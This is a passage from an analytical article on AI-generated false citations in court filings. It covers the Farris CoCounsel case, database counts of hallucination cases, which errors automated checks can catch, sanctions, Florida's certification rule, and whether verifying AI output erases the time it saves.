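Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. LexisNexis had also withdrawn from an earlier Vals study. It told Artificial Lawyer that an upgrade to its product had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate" (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). The objection has some merit, but a company that often upgrades its product could make it about any test. Neither study gives lawyers a current hallucination rate for the two biggest research platforms. About a third of cited claims on HalluHard's legal questions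 failed even with web search, which suggests that hallucination was still a problem at the end of 2025.

### Three quotations that no court wrote

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerns briefs drafted on one of those platforms. John Farris was appealing his sentence, which a judge had increased because Farris had a leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed a brief with the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI assistant.

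The name made the appeal judges suspicious, and they found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited. One was attributed to the commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines, and the other two to *Washington* and *Anthony*, real decisions of the same court. The judges looked for similar wording in other relevant authorities and found none, so a mix-up of sources seemed unlikely.

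The brief also misstated both decisions. It claimed that the court in *Washington* had reversed a sentence increase, and quoted it as saying that "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient", but the court had upheld the increase. The brief quoted *Anthony* as finding "no evidence" that the defendant had supervised anyone, although the defendant had conceded being a supervisor.

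Howe admitted that the quotations came from AI. A staff member had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours without properly checking its authorities.

The court in *Farris* did not examine how CoCounsel had produced the quotations, whether the software had retrieved the two decisions before writing, or how often such errors occur, so the case does not establish how reliable CoCounsel is. The judges did cite the study by Magesh and colleagues and warned that lawyers must understand how a tool can fail "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

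The court was much more definite about the lawyer. It said Howe had a duty to verify every citation, whatever tool he used, and could not leave staff to supervise AI output. Citing real cases did not excuse him. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case, and referred the matter for possible discipline. It also acknowledged his candour and his 40-year career without prior discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

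The case also shows that quotation marks are not evidence of copying, because a language model generates them like any other character. Constrained decoding would have prevented Howe's false quotations, and comparison with the source would have exposed them. Neither would have corrected the claim that the court reversed in *Washington*, because a brief can quote an opinion accurately and still misstate its outcome.

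In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa recounts how the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd* told the court in January 2026 that a Delaware lawyer's brief for the other side contained invented quotations. The lawyer filed a correction the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Software that checks quotations would have flagged the first version and passed the second, though the second was just as wrong about the law.

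That lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but spared the firm, which had a policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

### Counting the cases

Charlotin started his database in April 2025. It held 129 cases when The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported on it soon afterwards, and 982 in early March 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the list and counted 2,184 cases as of 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. The total has since passed 2,300.

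A cumulative total can only rise, so it shows little about the current trend. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools.

That may be right, but the latest quarters are the least complete because new decisions take time to reach the database. Rulings can also come months after the filings they concern, as in *Leiske*, so a decline in autumn partly reflects what lawyers filed in spring.

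In Vaquill AI's analysis, people representing themselves account for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587. That split of roughly 60 to 40 had hardly changed since March. US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

Most lawyers who submit filings with AI errors probably work in small firms. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn) found that 90% of the firms in 114 US cases up to October 2025 were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. This doesn't prove that small firms make more errors per filing, since small firms are by far the most common.

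Courts seldom establish which tool a lawyer used. Only 117 of the 587 lawyer entries name one. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. Some lawyers have got into trouble even with specialised tools, but nobody can tell from these numbers which product is safer without knowing how many lawyers use each one.

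### Which errors a text comparison would catch

The database has separate categories for invented cases, false quotations, misrepresented authorities and outdated authorities. One filing can contain several kinds of error. The entry for *Mata* lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* found that 91% of 342 US cases up to October 2025 involved invented cases or citations, so at most 9% involved only subtler errors, such as a false quotation from a real decision. The mix may have shifted since. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or false statements of law, as quoted in Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026).

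| Error | Example | Would comparing text catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented case | The decisions cited in *Mata* | Yes, if the check looks up the name and the citation together |
| False quotation from a real case | The lines attributed to *Washington* and *Anthony* | Yes, if the check has the full opinion |
| Misrepresented case | The claim that *Washington* reversed a longer sentence | No |
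| Outdated law | The abortion test from *Casey* | No |

In the first row, the case name has to match the citation because an invented case sometimes carries the volume and page number of a real one. In the second, the software has to allow for the square brackets and ellipses that lawyers use to mark changes in a quotation. Both checks are fairly easy to automate, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, consider having courts run them.

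Readers need a citator, a service that shows whether later courts have overruled a case, to detect outdated law. Even a citator would not have revealed the *Casey* error, because Lexis showed a positive symbol next to the case the answer cited.

In *Mata*, these two checks would have found 11 of the 18 listed errors, but a lawyer would have had to find the other seven, all misrepresentations, by reading. The errors that software detects best are also the ones most likely to get a lawyer caught, so wider use of such checks could reduce entries in the database faster than it reduces bad legal argument.

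### Why the count is not an error rate

The database can't be used to calculate an error rate because it gives neither the total number of errors nor the number of chances to make them. It includes only errors that someone noticed, that a judge discussed more than in passing, and that Charlotin found. Misread holdings are probably the most undercounted. But the database also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) likewise combines suspected and confirmed cases.

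The number of known cases varies by source. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared three collections in early June 2026. Charlotin's had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 known US cases involving AI hallucinations with roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, a rate of one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to law firms, cautions that the true number of errors is almost certainly higher. The bigger problem is that the 40 million cases include every lawsuit in which nobody used AI. If AI had helped to write a filing in only 1% of the 40 million, the same 955 cases would amount to about one in 420. The 1% is hypothetical, since nobody has measured the real share, but using it changes the rate a hundredfold.

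### Sanctions and Florida's filing rule

Most penalties against lawyers are modest. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 a payment of more than one dollar. The median payment was $3,000. Some of the larger sums cover the other side's legal fees, including the highest, $110,204.38 in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers in that case had deleted the invented cases but left the statements of law that relied on them, and the court called this a cover-up. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a Chicago housing case in which the court ordered a large firm to pay $49,500 and its lawyer $10,000 over 14 misrepresented points of law.

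A lawyer's conduct after an error is discovered can matter as much as the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made a similar point in *Lnu v. Blanche*, where it suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. People who represent themselves have no law licence at risk, but courts can dismiss their cases. In 2023, a Maine court dismissed one such person's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's fees and costs.

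Some courts have tried to prevent errors by making lawyers disclose that they used AI. Florida dropped that approach in May 2026. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) amended the state's rules so that anyone who signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The amended rules expressly allow sanctions if this is untrue. A second order overrode local requirements to disclose or certify AI use, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 15 June and also covers people without a lawyer.

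Asking about the authorities instead of the software seems sensible, because the signer is in the same position whether the false citation came from ChatGPT, CoCounsel or a careless colleague, and a court doesn't have to establish which it was. An invented case plainly breaks the rule. It is less clear whether a real case is "accurately cited" when the page number is right but the stated holding is wrong, and courts will have to decide.

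### Warnings in the databases

Court decisions that discuss false citations can introduce them into the databases that lawyers and AI tools search. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling. According to UNC Law Library, both Westlaw and Lexis at first included the invented opinion's full text and added links to the citations inside it, some of which led to other invented cases.

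Both companies replaced the text with an image within days. Until then, a program checking quotations against either database could have found an exact match for words ChatGPT had made up.

Both platforms now put a notice above such decisions. Westlaw's refers to "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel" and adds that the court is not their source. In June 2026, Lexis was introducing a new version of its notice, with a pink triangle and the words "references to unverifiable citations that may be invalid". Neither platform is supposed to link the false citations, but both have occasionally linked one to the real case that shares its number.

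These notices warn about other people's errors in court records, but they don't show whether an answer from the platform's own AI is sound. They do seem to limit the spread of false cases, since only one other court has cited *Varghese*, in a decision about disciplining a lawyer.

### Whether errors have slowed adoption

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues described hallucination as a critical flaw that hindered adoption, but the early surveys they cite show that many law firms were trying AI anyway. By January 2024, at least 41 of the 100 largest US firms had begun using some form of AI, and 35% of a broader group of 384 firms worked with at least one provider of generative AI. But in a survey of 1,200 British lawyers, only 14% used such tools at least weekly.

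Most later figures come from sellers. Thomson Reuters' *Beyond chatbots* reports that 85% of the 100 highest-earning US firms have adopted CoCounsel, and the company's *CoCounsel Legal Monthly Insider* (2026) reports that more than a million professionals have chosen it. These numbers can't be compared directly with the 2024 surveys, because a firm can buy a licence for everyone and have only a few people use it, perhaps to sort documents rather than to find precedents.

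Even if marketing has greatly inflated these figures, errors seem unlikely to have kept large firms from buying these tools. Errors may still limit what the firms use the tools for, but these figures don't show whether they do. A survey would have to ask lawyers which tasks they avoid using AI for and why.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

According to Magesh and colleagues, lawyers who check every proposition and citation by hand undercut the efficiency gains expected from AI, but those who don't risk breaching their duties of competence and supervision. They also quote an assessment by law firms that the need for review makes efficiency gains "difficult to measure".

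A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a lawyer needs n usable cases. By hand, finding them takes f minutes and reading each takes c minutes. With AI, getting an answer takes a minutes, but a share h of the cited cases turn out not to support the point, so the lawyer has to read n / (1 − h) cases to end up with n good ones. The time saved is

f − a − c · n · h / (1 − h).

The lawyer has to read the n good cases either way, so that time doesn't affect the comparison. The last term is the time wasted on bad citations. Suppose a lawyer needs six cases, finding them by hand takes 60 minutes, getting an answer from the AI takes 10, and reading each case takes 10. If a third of the AI's citations are bad, the lawyer reads nine cases and still saves 20 minutes. If half are bad, the lawyer reads twelve and loses 10 minutes.

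All these numbers are invented, and real research is messier because a bad citation may also lead a lawyer to pursue the wrong argument. But on these assumptions, checking cancels the time saved only when the tool is wrong quite often. Better retrieval therefore saves time as well as preventing embarrassing errors. Showing the relevant passage next to each claim would help by lowering c, though a lawyer who reads only the passage could miss that it was one side's argument.

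In the same example, a lawyer who checks the nine cases saves 20 minutes and one who reads none of them saves 110, so it is tempting to skip the check. Howe spent six hours on his draft but did not use that time to check the cases.

Direct measurements would be better than a formula. Vals AI recorded how long the products and the lawyers took to answer, but it stopped timing the products when the answer was complete, before anyone had checked it. A useful study would time lawyers until they had a brief they were willing to sign, and then count the errors left in it.

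Such a study would still miss the time that everyone else involved in a case loses when a lawyer skips the checking. Opposing lawyers have to search for cases that don't exist, and clients like Farris wait longer for a decision. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* notes that the extra work reaches federal courts that already have too few judges and a backlog of cases. The lawyer who skipped the checking may still save time, even after paying a $3,000 penalty.
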